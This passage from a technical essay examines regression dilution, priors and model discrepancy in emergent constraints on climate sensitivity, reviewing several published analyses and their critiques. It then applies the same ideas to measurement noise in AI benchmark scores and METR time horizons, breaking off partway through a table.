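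The practical advantage of a prior on ECS, shown in the last row, is that the posterior from one analysis can be the prior for another. Using the latest version of each model, Renoult and colleagues got 0.7 to 5.2 K from the ice age alone and 0.4 to 4.5 K from the Pliocene alone. When they used the ice age posterior as the prior for the Pliocene analysis, the range was narrower than either. This requires the two analyses to have independent errors. Renoult and colleagues acknowledge that some models appear in both ensembles and may have the same biases in both.

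Sansom and Williamson could not reproduce several of the preprint's intervals. For the older Pliocene models they obtained 0.4 to 6.3 K where the preprint had 0.5 to 5.0 K, and they suspected that too few random samples caused the difference. A sign error in their printed code probably explains at least part of it. The code centres the prior for the slope on −1 in both periods, whereas the published article centres it on +1 for the Pliocene, when more sensitive models should show more warming. The wrong sign would weaken the constraint and raise the upper limit.

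### Priors when there are few models

The seven PMIP3 models show almost no relationship between ECS and ice-age cooling, yet the ECS range narrows from 0.5–28.7 K in the prior to 0.7–5.5 K. Most of that narrowing must come from the priors on the regression line.

In a rough calculation with the scatter fixed at its least-squares value, the least-squares slope for PMIP3 is −0.11 K of tropical temperature per kelvin of ECS. Adding the prior on the slope moves it to −0.22, and adding the prior on the intercept as well moves it to −0.53. The intercept prior favours a line that passes near the origin, because a climate that did not respond to carbon dioxide would hardly have cooled in the tropics during the ice age. The PMIP3 models average an ECS of 3.5 K and a cooling of 2.7 K, so a line from near the origin to that point has to slope downwards. The same priors move the PMIP2 slope only from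 −0.47 to −0.56. The two ensembles therefore end up with nearly the same line, although only PMIP2 contains evidence for it.

Renoult and colleagues tested other priors for the slope, centred on −0.5 and −2, and the limits of the ice-age range changed by only about 0.2 K. This is only partly reassuring, because they kept the same prior on the intercept, which strongly influenced the result. The physical argument for that prior is good, but the result depends on theory as well as the seven simulations, so a sensitivity test should also vary the intercept prior.

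The prior on ECS matters more as the correlation weakens. For the PMIP2 models, replacing the Cauchy prior with a uniform one between 0 and 10 K widened the range from 1.0–4.5 K to 0.8–5.0 K. For both sets together, the range widened from 0.7–4.8 K to 0.6–5.4 K. Lewis would prefer priors derived from the likelihood and designed to give intervals close to their nominal coverage. That would remove one subjective choice but also discard the physical knowledge that makes the weaker ensembles usable.

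Renoult and colleagues also doubled the standard deviation of the scatter for the real climate to allow for discrepancy, which raised the upper limit for both PMIP sets from 4.8 to 5.8 K. Sansom and Williamson object that larger scatter can't substitute for a different slope, because an error in the slope matters more the further the real climate lies from the centre of the ensemble.

### What the data cannot identify

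Unlike a prior on the slope, a prior on the amount of noise may still matter however many models are added. Suppose that each model has one recorded predictor and one response, and that all distributions are normal. The data then determine only five numbers: two means, two variances and a covariance. But the errors-in-variables model has six unknowns: $\mu$, $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$, $\sigma_x^2$, $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma^2$. In the worked example with a true slope of 2, all of these combinations fit any data set equally well.

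| Noise variance $\sigma_u^2$ | True variance $\sigma_x^2$ | Slope $\beta_1$ | Scatter variance $\sigma^2$ | Average response at $x^*=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.58 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.05 | 4.8 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 6.0 |
| 0.56 | 0.94 | 2.13 | 0 | 6.4 |

Every row implies a variance of 1.5 for the recorded predictor, a variance of 4.25 for the response and a covariance of 2. The slopes in the rows range between the bounds given by ordinary and reverse regression. A larger ensemble would estimate the variances and covariance more precisely but would not help distinguish between the rows, so their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. Software will still produce a smooth posterior for the slope, and users cannot tell from its shape that the data did not supply it. If the distributions are skewed, the data could in principle distinguish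 between the rows, but a few dozen models are far too few to rely on that.

Repeated runs of the same model give a direct estimate of the noise variance. Sansom and colleagues used 50 historical runs from 13 models, which leaves 37 independent comparisons within models. If all the models had the same internal variability, these would determine the noise variance to within about 23% (one standard error). The variance can also be estimated from other simulations, provided the estimate applies to the models in the ensemble. Williamson and colleagues describe one study that used 100 historical runs of a single climate model, and others that used very long simulations with constant greenhouse gases.

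Repeated model runs are only indirect evidence about the real climate. Sansom and colleagues use the models' variability to help estimate natural variability, because the observed record is a single run. They also explain that estimating even the present-day discrepancy would take an extremely long series of observations, and that there are no future observations from which to estimate the rest. The analyst therefore has to fix $\kappa$ in advance. Raising it from 1.2 to 2 would make the standard deviation of the real climate's scatter about the line two thirds larger, and more runs of the existing models could not show which value is right.

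## Re-analyses of published climate constraints

Several researchers have recalculated Cox and colleagues' constraint on ECS to include uncertainties that the original left out. The original 66% interval was 2.2 to 3.4 K, narrower than the 1.5 to 4.5 K that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave at the time for the same probability.

### Climate sensitivity from temperature fluctuations

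Cox and colleagues' predictor combines the size of year-to-year fluctuations in global temperature with how long they last. After removing the warming trend, they computed

$$\Psi=\frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{-\ln a}}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of temperature and $a$ is the correlation between one year's temperature and the next. The physical argument treats the climate as a single store of heat with capacity $C$, which random heating $Q$ disturbs and which loses $k$ units of heat for each degree of warming:

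$$C\frac{dT}{dt}=-kT+Q$$

In this model $a=e^{-k/C}$ and $\sigma_T^2=\sigma_Q^2/(2kC)$. The heat capacity cancels, which leaves $\Psi=\sigma_Q/(\sqrt2\,k)$. Since ECS is $F/k$, where $F$ is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, ECS should be proportional to $\Psi$:

$$\text{ECS}=\sqrt2\,\frac{F}{\sigma_Q}\,\Psi$$

The theory predicts a slope of 12.2 when $F/\sigma_Q$ takes the models' average value. Williamson and Sansom obtained a similar slope, 12.08, in the published version of their refit (12.06 in the preprint). They also found an intercept of 1.23 K, which the theory doesn't support because its line has no intercept. At the observed $\Psi$ of 0.13, the fitted line gives an ECS of 2.8 K, while the theory alone gives 1.6 K.

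Observational error, which Cox and colleagues did include, hardly affects the result. Leaving it out would narrow Williamson and Sansom's 66% interval only from 2.20–3.41 K to about 2.23–3.37 K.

Noise in the models' own values of $\Psi$ is a larger problem for the slope. In the doctoral thesis *Theory-based emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, Nijsse (2020) refitted the line with 49 runs of the same 16 models. The slope rose by a fifth, to 14.5, and the intercept fell to about 0.9 K, as expected if noise had flattened the original line. But the 66% interval moved only slightly, to 2.1–3.3 K. The observed $\Psi$ is just 0.04 below the models' average, so even a much steeper line lowers the prediction by only 0.1 K.

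Nijsse also tested the assumption that the observational error is normally distributed. In simulations, $\Psi$ had a long upper tail, and allowing for a strongly skewed error gave an interval of 2.1 to 3.6 K.

To compare methods, Nijsse generated artificial ensembles of 16 models with a true slope of 1. The standard deviation was 1 for the true predictors, 0.4 for the scatter and 0.4 for the noise in a single run. Orthogonal regression used the average of each model's runs.

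| Method | Slope, run counts as in CMIP5 | Slope, 20 runs per model | Coverage of 90% intervals, as in CMIP5 | Coverage, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, one run per model | 0.86 | 0.86 | 92% | 93% |
| Least squares, averaged runs | 0.91 | 0.99 | 91% | 90% |
| Orthogonal regression | 1.04 | 1.08 | 87% | 83% |
| Hierarchical model | 0.91 | 0.98 | 92% | 92% |

The reliability ratio of a single run is 1/1.16, or 0.86, which matches the first row. Orthogonal regression overshoots because it assumes equal error on both axes, but an average of 20 runs has only a twentieth of the noise variance of a single run. Setting $\delta=1$ in the Deming formula gives 1.08, the value in the table.

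The hierarchical model does no better than least squares on averaged runs because, as Nijsse writes it, it has no distribution for how true predictors vary across models. This amounts to a flat prior on each true predictor. Integrating over that prior leaves the response centred on the uncorrected line, with the noise added to the scatter. Sansom and colleagues include the missing distribution, $x_i\sim N(\mu,\sigma_x^2)$, which corrects the slope. The steeper line in Nijsse's refit of the real data therefore probably comes from averaging the runs.

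Least squares also has an advantage in this test, because the artificial target comes from the same population as the models. The test doesn't measure performance when the real climate follows a different line.

### Giving the real climate its own line

Williamson and Sansom allow for that possibility by giving the real climate its own intercept, slope and scatter:

$$y^*\mid x^*\sim N(\beta_0^*+\beta_1^*x^*,\ \sigma^{*2})$$

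$$(\beta_0^*,\beta_1^*)\sim N\big((\beta_0,\beta_1),\ \Sigma^*\big),\qquad \sigma^*\sim FN(\sigma,\ \xi^*)$$

$FN$ is a folded normal distribution, a normal distribution with its negative values made positive. The matrix $\Sigma^*$ contains the extra variances of the intercept and slope and the correlation between them. The parameter $\xi^*$ controls how far the real climate's scatter may differ from the models'.

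A regression line has no obvious meaning for a single climate. Williamson and Sansom suggest imagining the line that large ensembles would show after modelling groups had improved their models as far as they could. A researcher can then ask how much the line might move between generations of models.

They first assumed that the real climate's coefficients and scatter could differ from the ensemble's true values, with as much uncertainty as the fit had left about those true values. This doubled the variances but widened the 66% interval only slightly, from 2.20–3.41 K to 2.17–3.43 K. The slope would still have been more than three standard deviations from zero, so the extra uncertainty allowed almost no chance that the relationship was absent in reality.

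Their default rule works backwards from that chance. A researcher states a confidence of $100(1-\alpha)$% that the constraint holds in the real world, and the rule gives the real slope a probability of $\alpha/2$ of having the opposite sign. If $q$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$, the slope's total standard deviation has to be $\hat\beta_1/q$. The ensemble fit already supplies some of this variance, so the rule adds the rest:

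$$\frac{\hat\beta_1^2}{q^2}-\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1)$$

The fitted slope in Cox and colleagues' constraint has a standard deviation of 2.65. At the IPCC's "likely" level (66%), $q$ is 0.95 and the total standard deviation rises to 12.7, slightly more than the slope itself.

A similar condition sets the variance of the intercept. If the slope were zero, the intercept should equal the current best guess for ECS, which Williamson and Sansom take to be 3 K. They set the scatter to have a probability of $\alpha/2$ of exceeding 1.5 K, their estimate of the current uncertainty in ECS. The table gives the resulting intervals in kelvin.

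| Confidence that the constraint holds | 66% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discrepancy allowed | 2.20 to 3.41 | 1.7 to 3.9 | 1.5 to 4.1 |
| Virtually certain (99%) | 2.17 to 3.43 | 1.55 to 4.05 | 1.21 to 4.39 |
| Very likely (90%) | 2.08 to 3.51 | 1.33 to 4.26 | 0.89 to 4.70 |
| Likely (66%) | 1.80 to 3.76 | 0.80 to 4.79 | 0.19 to 5.40 |
| Coin flip (50%) | 1.53 to 4.06 | 0.31 to 5.27 | −0.41 to 5.99 |

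The two rounded intervals in the first row follow from the ensemble fit with a t distribution, and the others are Williamson and Sansom's. (Their preprint has 1.81 to 3.79 K for the 66% interval at "likely" confidence.)

Williamson and Sansom conclude that reasonable doubt widens the interval slightly and still leaves a useful result. This is fair for the 66% intervals at high confidence. But at the "likely" level, the 66% interval is 62% wider than with no discrepancy, and the 95% interval is nearly twice as wide. The chance of an ECS above 4.5 K, which Cox and colleagues put at less than 1%, is then more than 5%, because 5% of the distribution lies above 4.79 K.

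Williamson and Sansom decline to say which row is appropriate, since they are not physicists. The 66% interval could be 1.3 K or 2.5 K wide, depending on a judgement that can't be made from the ensemble. They insist that the first row is wrong even if the physics is sound. They also think nobody should use the rule for a constraint found by searching through model output. One scientist told them that "nobody publishes an emergent constraint that doesn't correlate", and strong correlations can arise by chance. With 43 imaginary models and 10,000 random outputs each, the strongest chance correlation was usually between 0.70 and 0.85.

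The modest widening also depends on the default assumption that errors in the real intercept and slope have the same correlation as in the ensemble fit, −0.95. A line that is steeper than expected then almost always has a lower intercept, so the two errors nearly cancel around the middle of the data. At "likely" confidence, the extra uncertainty in the height of the line at the observed $\Psi$ is only about 0.6 K. With independent errors it would be about 2.4 K, and the constraint would be nearly useless.

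Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since the result then depends on where one puts the zero of the predictor. But the correlation of −0.95 has no physical basis. As Williamson and Sansom say, it comes from the geometry of fitting a line. One of their examples of discrepancy is a missing process that makes every model underestimate ECS by 2 K. That would raise the whole line without changing its slope, which the default nearly rules out, although their software lets users enter such a judgement by hand.

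### Four other constraints on climate sensitivity

Williamson and Sansom applied the same rule to four other constraints on ECS, refitted to CMIP5 models only. The intervals are again in kelvin.

| Constraint | Predictor | 66% interval, no discrepancy | 66% interval, "likely" | Change in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues (2014) | mixing of air in the lower atmosphere | 3.59 to 5.02 | 2.61 to 6.04 | 2.4 times |
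| Brient and Schneider (2016) | response of low-cloud reflection to temperature | 3.10 to 4.31 | 2.52 to 4.88 | 2.0 times |
| Tian (2015) | error in the simulated tropical rain belt | 2.66 to 4.14 | 2.27 to 4.54 | 1.5 times |
| Zhai and colleagues (2015) | seasonal change in low cloud over the sea | 2.52 to 4.33 | 2.48 to 4.35 | 1.0 times |

Zhai and colleagues' interval hardly changes, but this does not make it the most robust of the four. The rule only adds variance that the ensemble fit lacks, so it adds little or nothing if the fitted slope is already very uncertain. That probably happened here, since the interval is identical to the original even at "virtually certain". Williamson and Sansom also warn that the tails of the distribution may grow even when the 66% interval stays the same.

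Sherwood and colleagues' interval widens most, and the rule itself explains much of this. Since the intercept has to reach 3 K when the slope is zero, the possible lines nearly cross where the fitted line passes 3 K. The added uncertainty in the height of the line is then roughly

$$\frac{|\hat y-3|}{q}$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction. For Sherwood and colleagues, $\hat y$ is 4.3 K, which gives about 1.4 K at "likely" confidence. For Cox and colleagues, with a prediction of 2.8 K, it gives only 0.2 K, and most of their extra uncertainty comes from elsewhere. The rule therefore penalises constraints for disagreeing with the earlier best guess as well as for weak physics.

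Some such penalty is reasonable, but because it does not move the centre of the interval, the more someone doubts Sherwood and colleagues' constraint, the more probable a sensitivity of 6 K becomes. This is strange, since the IPCC range that a doubter would fall back on ends at 4.5 K. If "likely" instead means a two-thirds chance that the constraint holds and a one-third chance that ECS is 3 ± 1.5 K, mixing the two distributions gives a 66% interval of about 2.8 to 4.9 K, with an upper end more than 1 K lower than in the table. The extra variance is a good way to express uncertainty about the slope, but not doubt about whether there is a relationship at all.

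When no discrepancy is assumed, Sherwood and colleagues' interval does not overlap with Cox and colleagues'. Williamson and Sansom note that the two analyses make incompatible assumptions about how ECS varies around its expected value, and they warn against averaging such results or favouring the region where they overlap. The gap doesn't prove that either interval is too narrow, because if their errors were independent, the two central estimates would differ by only about one and a half standard errors.

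### Historical warming and the missing intercept

An unexpected intercept also caused a dispute over another constraint. *Emergent constraints on transient climate response (TCR) and equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS)* (Nijsse, Cox and Williamson, 2020) used warming since 1975 as the predictor and obtained a transient climate response of 1.68 K from 26 CMIP6 models, with a 5–95% range of 1.0 to 2.3 K. Lewis, who reported these figures in a blog post the same month, called the method fatally flawed. A model with no transient response should show no warming, so the fitted line should pass through the origin, but the published line reaches zero warming at a response of about 0.7 K.

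Lewis refitted the line with and without an intercept. He read the observed warming, 0.606 K, off a chart in the paper.

| Fit | Models | Transient response |
|---|---|---|
| With intercept | CMIP5 and CMIP6 | 1.62 K |
| With intercept | CMIP6 | 1.66 K |
| Through the origin | CMIP5 and CMIP6 | 1.43 K |
| Through the origin | CMIP5 | 1.37 K |
| Through the origin | CMIP6 | 1.50 K |
| Through the origin, warming regressed on response | CMIP5 and CMIP6 | 1.47 K |

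Lewis combined the two directions of regression to get a preferred estimate of 1.45 K, with a 5–95% range of 1.18 to 1.74 K. That range is much narrower than the original mainly because it leaves out the scatter of models about the regression line. Observational error alone would give about 1.18 to 1.72 K. Lewis acknowledges that the range does not cover every source of uncertainty.

He also cites an $R^2$ of 0.97 as evidence that the line through the origin fits very well. For such lines, software usually measures $R^2$ against a prediction of zero instead of the average response. If the models' responses averaged 2 K with a standard deviation of 0.4 K, guessing 2 K for every model would already give an $R^2$ of 0.96.

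The statistics chapter of Nijsse's thesis, submitted two months later, explains how an intercept can appear when the physics has none, though the thesis is not a reply to Lewis. One cause is regression dilution, which flattens the fitted line so that it crosses the vertical axis too high. In simulations with a simple climate model, dilution contributed more to the intercept of the $\Psi$ constraint than any other cause did. Differences between models in radiative forcing, the extra heating from a given change in the atmosphere, also added to the intercept. All the effects together more than accounted for the 1.23 K.

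Dilution is unlikely to explain the whole intercept in the warming constraint. The fitted slope is roughly 1.5 with an intercept and about 2.4 when the line is forced through the origin. If noise caused all of the difference, the reliability ratio would be 0.64, and more than a third of the variance in the models' warming would be noise. That seems high for averages over several runs. The true relationship could also curve below the range of the models, in which case forcing a straight line through the origin would distort the fit within that range.

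Lewis has identified a real weakness, but it does not justify his recommendation to discount the result. The two fits to the combined ensemble differ by 0.19 K, about half the standard deviation of the original estimate. The choice of models and period matters at least as much for ECS. According to Lewis, Nijsse and colleagues obtained 2.6 K from warming up to 2019, but 1.9 K from a larger set of models and warming up to 2014.

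### An error in the warming pattern that models share

None of these corrections deals with an error that most of the models share. Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024) investigated one such error, in the simulated pattern of ocean warming, in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints*. They first reproduced the usual constraint with 59 CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. The observed warming rate between 1981 and 2014, 0.18 °C per decade, gave an ECS of 2.7 °C, with a 5–95% range of 1.5 to 3.9 °C.

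Over those years, the western tropical Pacific warmed strongly, while the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled. Most models simulate more even warming. Warming in the western Pacific helps the planet lose heat to space, whereas warming in the other two regions has the opposite effect, largely through changes in clouds. The observed pattern therefore held back global warming in a way that the simulated patterns did not.

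To measure the effect, Armour and colleagues used effective climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide if the feedbacks of a particular period persisted. In the models, this value for 1981–2014 is nearly the same as ECS, which is why recent warming predicts ECS so well across the ensemble. They then ran the atmospheric components of eight models with sea temperatures set to observed values. The effective sensitivity averaged 2.1 °C and was low even in models with a high ECS.

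From these values they estimated how fast each model would have warmed with the observed pattern. The rates fell by 0.09 °C per decade on average, and most for the models with the highest ECS. All eight ended up close to the observed rate, so little correlation remained between warming and ECS. Slow warming since 1981 would then be compatible with a high ECS as well as a low one.

In the notation used for measurement error, the recorded predictor of each model is now

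$$w_i=x_i+u_i+b_i$$

where $x_i$ is the warming that the model would show with the observed pattern, $u_i$ is noise and $b_i$ is the error from the wrong pattern. Averaging many runs removes $u_i$ but leaves $b_i$. Using one run as an instrument for another doesn't help either, because the error is in both. And since $b_i$ is larger in models with a high ECS, it creates a relationship, whereas independent noise would weaken one.

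Correcting for dilution would make the estimate of ECS less accurate. The error in the pattern has already biased the estimate low, and because the observed warming is below the models' average, a steeper line would lower it further. Armour and colleagues used Deming regression to remove dilution from their feedback estimates, where random noise was the problem, but for the line across models they had to change the predictor values.

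Williamson and Sansom's extra variance can allow for such an error but does not correct it. Their default distribution centres the real climate's line on the ensemble's, so it treats errors in either direction as equally likely. Here the direction is known, so an analyst should also move the centre. The IPCC's 2021 assessment had judged that constraints based on recent warming were more likely than not biased low, but it made no correction because nobody had yet estimated the size of the bias. According to Armour and colleagues, it still used these constraints as its strongest evidence for the upper end of the ECS range.

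Some of the evidence against the constraint is weaker than the rest. The corrected warming rates come from a regression of warming on effective sensitivity, so any model with an effective sensitivity near 2 °C necessarily gets a corrected rate near the observed one. A test with a simple energy-balance model has the same limitation, because Armour and colleagues set the effective sensitivity to the observed value in every version. Their experiments with a full climate model, CESM1-CAM5, provide better evidence. They moved the model towards the observed pattern by adjusting winds over the Southern Ocean and, separately, by adding Antarctic meltwater. Both changes slowed the model's warming, bringing it closer to the observed rate.

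That is still only one model. Armour and colleagues assume that the observed pattern could have occurred whatever the real ECS is, and they say more work is needed to learn whether models with an ECS above about 4 °C can produce it. If such models cannot, slow warming would again be evidence against a high ECS.

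## Repeated measurement: how noisy benchmark scores are

Climate modellers learn how noisy a predictor is by running the same model again. Evaluators of language models can do the same with far less computation. They can repeat a question, draw new questions or rerun a whole test with different software, and each kind of repetition reveals a different source of error. Repetition cannot reveal an error that occurs every time, such as a wrong answer key.

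Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark score as

$$Y=h_{b,v}(\theta;\,p,r,j)+\varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ and $v$ are the benchmark and its version, $p$ is the prompt or agent software, $r$ is the computing budget for answering, and $j$ is the scoring procedure. The random error $\varepsilon$ averages out over repetitions. Errors in $h$ are systematic because they stay the same as long as the setup is unchanged.

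The dilution formula covers any error that varies from model to model and is unrelated to the response, even if the error is systematic for each model. An unusually easy set of questions raises every model's score by about the same amount, which leaves the slope unchanged. A prompt format that happens to suit some models better than others creates a systematic error in each model's score, but across the ensemble these errors act like random noise and flatten the line. Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, may be worst in the newest models, which also tend to have the best agent scores. If so, the error is related to the response, and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the wrong correction.

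| Source of error | How to measure it | Effect on a line fitted across models |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | binomial formula, or scores on random halves | flattens it, apart from luck that all the models share |
| Sampled answers | ask the same questions again | flattens it |
| Training seed and checkpoint | retrain the model, or score its last few checkpoints | flattens it if the response does not change too |
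| Prompts and agent software | same questions in another setup | flattens it if the setup favours models haphazardly |
| Faulty questions | expert review | rescales or bends it |
| Contamination | compare public with private questions | depends on which models saw the questions |
| Scoring rules | rescore the same answers | shifts or stretches the predictor, perhaps only for some models |

(A training seed fixes the random choices made during training, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved along the way.)

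### Question sampling

Suppose that a model would answer a share $p$ of all questions of some kind correctly, and that its benchmark contains $n$ independent draws from them. With one attempt at each question, the score has a binomial standard error of

$$\sigma_u=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 200 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/200}$, or 3.2 percentage points. If the true scores of the models in an ensemble have a standard deviation of 15 points, $\lambda$ is 225/(225 + 10.5), or about 0.96, and dilution lowers the fitted slope by only about 4%. If they have a standard deviation of only 3 points, as they might when a forecaster compares only frontier models, $\lambda$ is 9/(9 + 10.5), or 0.46, and the fitted slope is less than half the true one.

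| Questions | $\lambda$, true spread 15 points | $\lambda$, true spread 5 points | $\lambda$, true spread 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The table is somewhat too pessimistic because its values are calculated as if the models' errors were independent. All the models answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two models' errors, only the part $\sigma_u^2(1-\rho)$ varies across models and dilutes the slope. With $\rho$ = 0.5, the value of 0.46 rises to 0.63. The formula can also be too optimistic, because several questions about one passage of text provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

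Splitting the benchmark into random halves avoids both assumptions, as long as related questions stay in the same half. If the two half-scores have a correlation of $r$ across models, the reliability of the full score is

$$\lambda=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A correlation of 0.5 between the halves gives a reliability of two thirds, but with only a handful of models, that correlation is a rough estimate.

### Sampled answers

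Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a question once and fail it the next time. Let $p_q$ be its chance of passing question $q$. With $k$ attempts at each question, the error variance becomes

$$\sigma_u^2=\frac1n\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_q)+\frac{\overline{p_q(1-p_q)}}{k}\right]$$

where the bar marks an average over questions. For $k=1$ this reduces to the binomial formula. More attempts shrink only the second term.

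Figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show how much repeated attempts help. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always passes about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If its chance of passing each mixed task is 50%, differences between tasks account for two thirds of the variance, and chance differences between attempts at the same task account for one third. Six attempts per task, METR's usual number, would then reduce the variance by 28%. Even unlimited attempts would reduce it by only 33%, so any further reduction would require more tasks.

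The first term, which comes from the choice of questions, counts as error only if the forecaster cares about more than these exact questions. Forecasters usually do, because they use a benchmark score to estimate a wider ability.

### Noise from training

Training the same model again with different random starting values or a different data order changes its scores slightly. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Signal and Noise* by training 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Few groups can afford to do this for large models. However, benchmarks that were noisier between training runs were also noisier between the last few checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order), and scoring these checkpoints requires no extra training.

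Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores. They define its signal as the gap between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar computing power, divided by those models' mean score. Their study covers 30 benchmarks and 465 models according to its main text, or 375 models according to its abstract.

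They call signal divided by noise the signal-to-noise ratio, but Bowman and colleagues' ratio of the same name compares two variances. Heineman's divides a range by a standard deviation, and the range includes noise and tends to grow with the number of models. For 25 values from a normal distribution, the range averages 3.93 standard deviations. A ratio $R$ among 25 models therefore corresponds very roughly to a reliability of

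$$\lambda\approx1-\left(\frac{3.93}{R}\right)^2$$

if checkpoint noise is the only error. The table applies this to their results for models with a billion parameters. Decision accuracy is how often the ranking of two small models, trained on different data, matches the ranking of two larger models trained on the same data. Guessing would give 50%. The last three columns replace the usual score with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer.

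| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Implied $\lambda$ | Decision accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte | Implied $\lambda$ | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 27.9 | 0.98 | 68% | 61.8 | 1.00 | 85% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 | 0.89 | 74% | 14.9 | 0.93 | 95% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 0.84 | 89% | 35.9 | 0.99 | 92% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 6.6 | 0.65 | 83% | 44.8 | 0.99 | 95% |
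| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | none | 51% | 88.6 | 1.00 | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | none | 46% | 7.0 | 0.68 | 77% |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, the scores of the best and worst of the 25 models differ by less than noise alone would normally produce. Models this small solve almost none of the problems, so the usual score is almost useless for telling which model is better, and decision accuracy is no better than chance.

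Across benchmarks, the ratio accounts for 63% of the variance in decision accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.626). Heineman and colleagues also predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from those of much smaller models, and their errors were larger on benchmarks with noisier scores ($R^2$ = 0.426, a correlation of 0.65). With 30 benchmarks, the 95% interval for the underlying correlation runs from about 0.38 to 0.82, so noise and prediction error are related, but only loosely.

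The measured noise is in the large model's score, which is the response, so it is not evidence of regression dilution. A noisy response limits how accurate any forecast can appear, even if the fitted curve is perfect. Training noise in the predictor is harder to classify. If a lucky seed improves a model on both the benchmark and agent tasks, the difference between the models is real. Training noise dilutes the slope only if it changes the benchmark score alone.

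### What the interventions gained

Switching to bits per byte raised the ratio for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 10.0 to 31.5. Decision accuracy for that average rose from 77.0% to 83.7%, and its prediction error fell from 2.3% to 0.4%. The drop in error is partly due to a change of target, because the forecast is now of bits per byte. Anyone who needs the percentage of correct answers still has to convert it. A higher ratio also doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast. On SQuAD, a reading test, the switch raised the ratio from 23.8 to 29.0 but raised the prediction error from 7.6% to 27.8%.

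Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints had a smaller effect. It raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3% and improved the forecasts for 20 of the 30 benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues write that decision accuracy improved on all but two tasks, but their table shows small losses on five of the 16 knowledge benchmarks it lists. Only people who have the checkpoints, generally the developer, can use this method.

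They also dropped noisy parts of benchmarks. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the whole test, and using only 6 topics of AutoBencher, a test written by a language model, raised it by 5 points. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the highlighted subset sizes are ones that did well. The shorter tests also cover less material.

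A low ratio is only a weak sign that a subject's questions or answer key contain errors. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which an earlier review had found errors in at least 5% of the questions, 10 were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. About 7 would be expected there by chance, since MMLU has 57 subjects.

### Reliability of METR's time horizons

METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, published estimates with 95% intervals that allow a calculation of $\lambda$ for frontier models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR gives each model a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software, and fits the curve

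$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets the steepness. The table lists five models in order of their horizons. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, one unit is a doubling, and the standard error is the width of the interval divided by 3.92.

| Model | Horizon in minutes | 95% interval | Log2 of horizon | Standard error |
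|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 | 5.91 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 58 to 170 | 6.66 | 0.40 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 6.92 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 7.74 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 8.32 | 0.54 |

The five logarithms have a variance of 0.889, and the squared standard errors average 0.209. If the errors are independent, the true variance is the difference, 0.680, and

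$$\lambda=\frac{0.680}{0.889}=0.765$$

The slope of a line with METR's horizon as its predictor would then be about a quarter too small. Adding two versions of GPT-4, with horizons of about three and a half minutes, raises $\lambda$ to 0.97. It rises because the new points are much further from the rest, although they are no more precise.

Five models are too few to estimate a variance precisely. If we treat them as a random sample, the uncertainty in their spread alone gives $\lambda$ a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.97.

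The errors are not independent either. METR computes each model's interval separately, using a bootstrap that resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. Each interval shows how much the horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks. But all five models attempted the same suite, so if it contains tasks that are easy for their length, all five horizons are too long. Costa makes the same point about METR's whole programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in an audit of the public record. Those 52 results are not independent measurements, because shared tasks and methods can produce correlated errors.

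An error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor does not bias the slope toward zero. If half of the error variance came from such errors, $\lambda$ would be 0.88 instead of 0.765.

METR also measured five models twice when it moved to new software for running its agents. Each model attempted the older suite of 170 tasks on both the old and the new software.

| Model | Horizon on old software | Horizon on new software |
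|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
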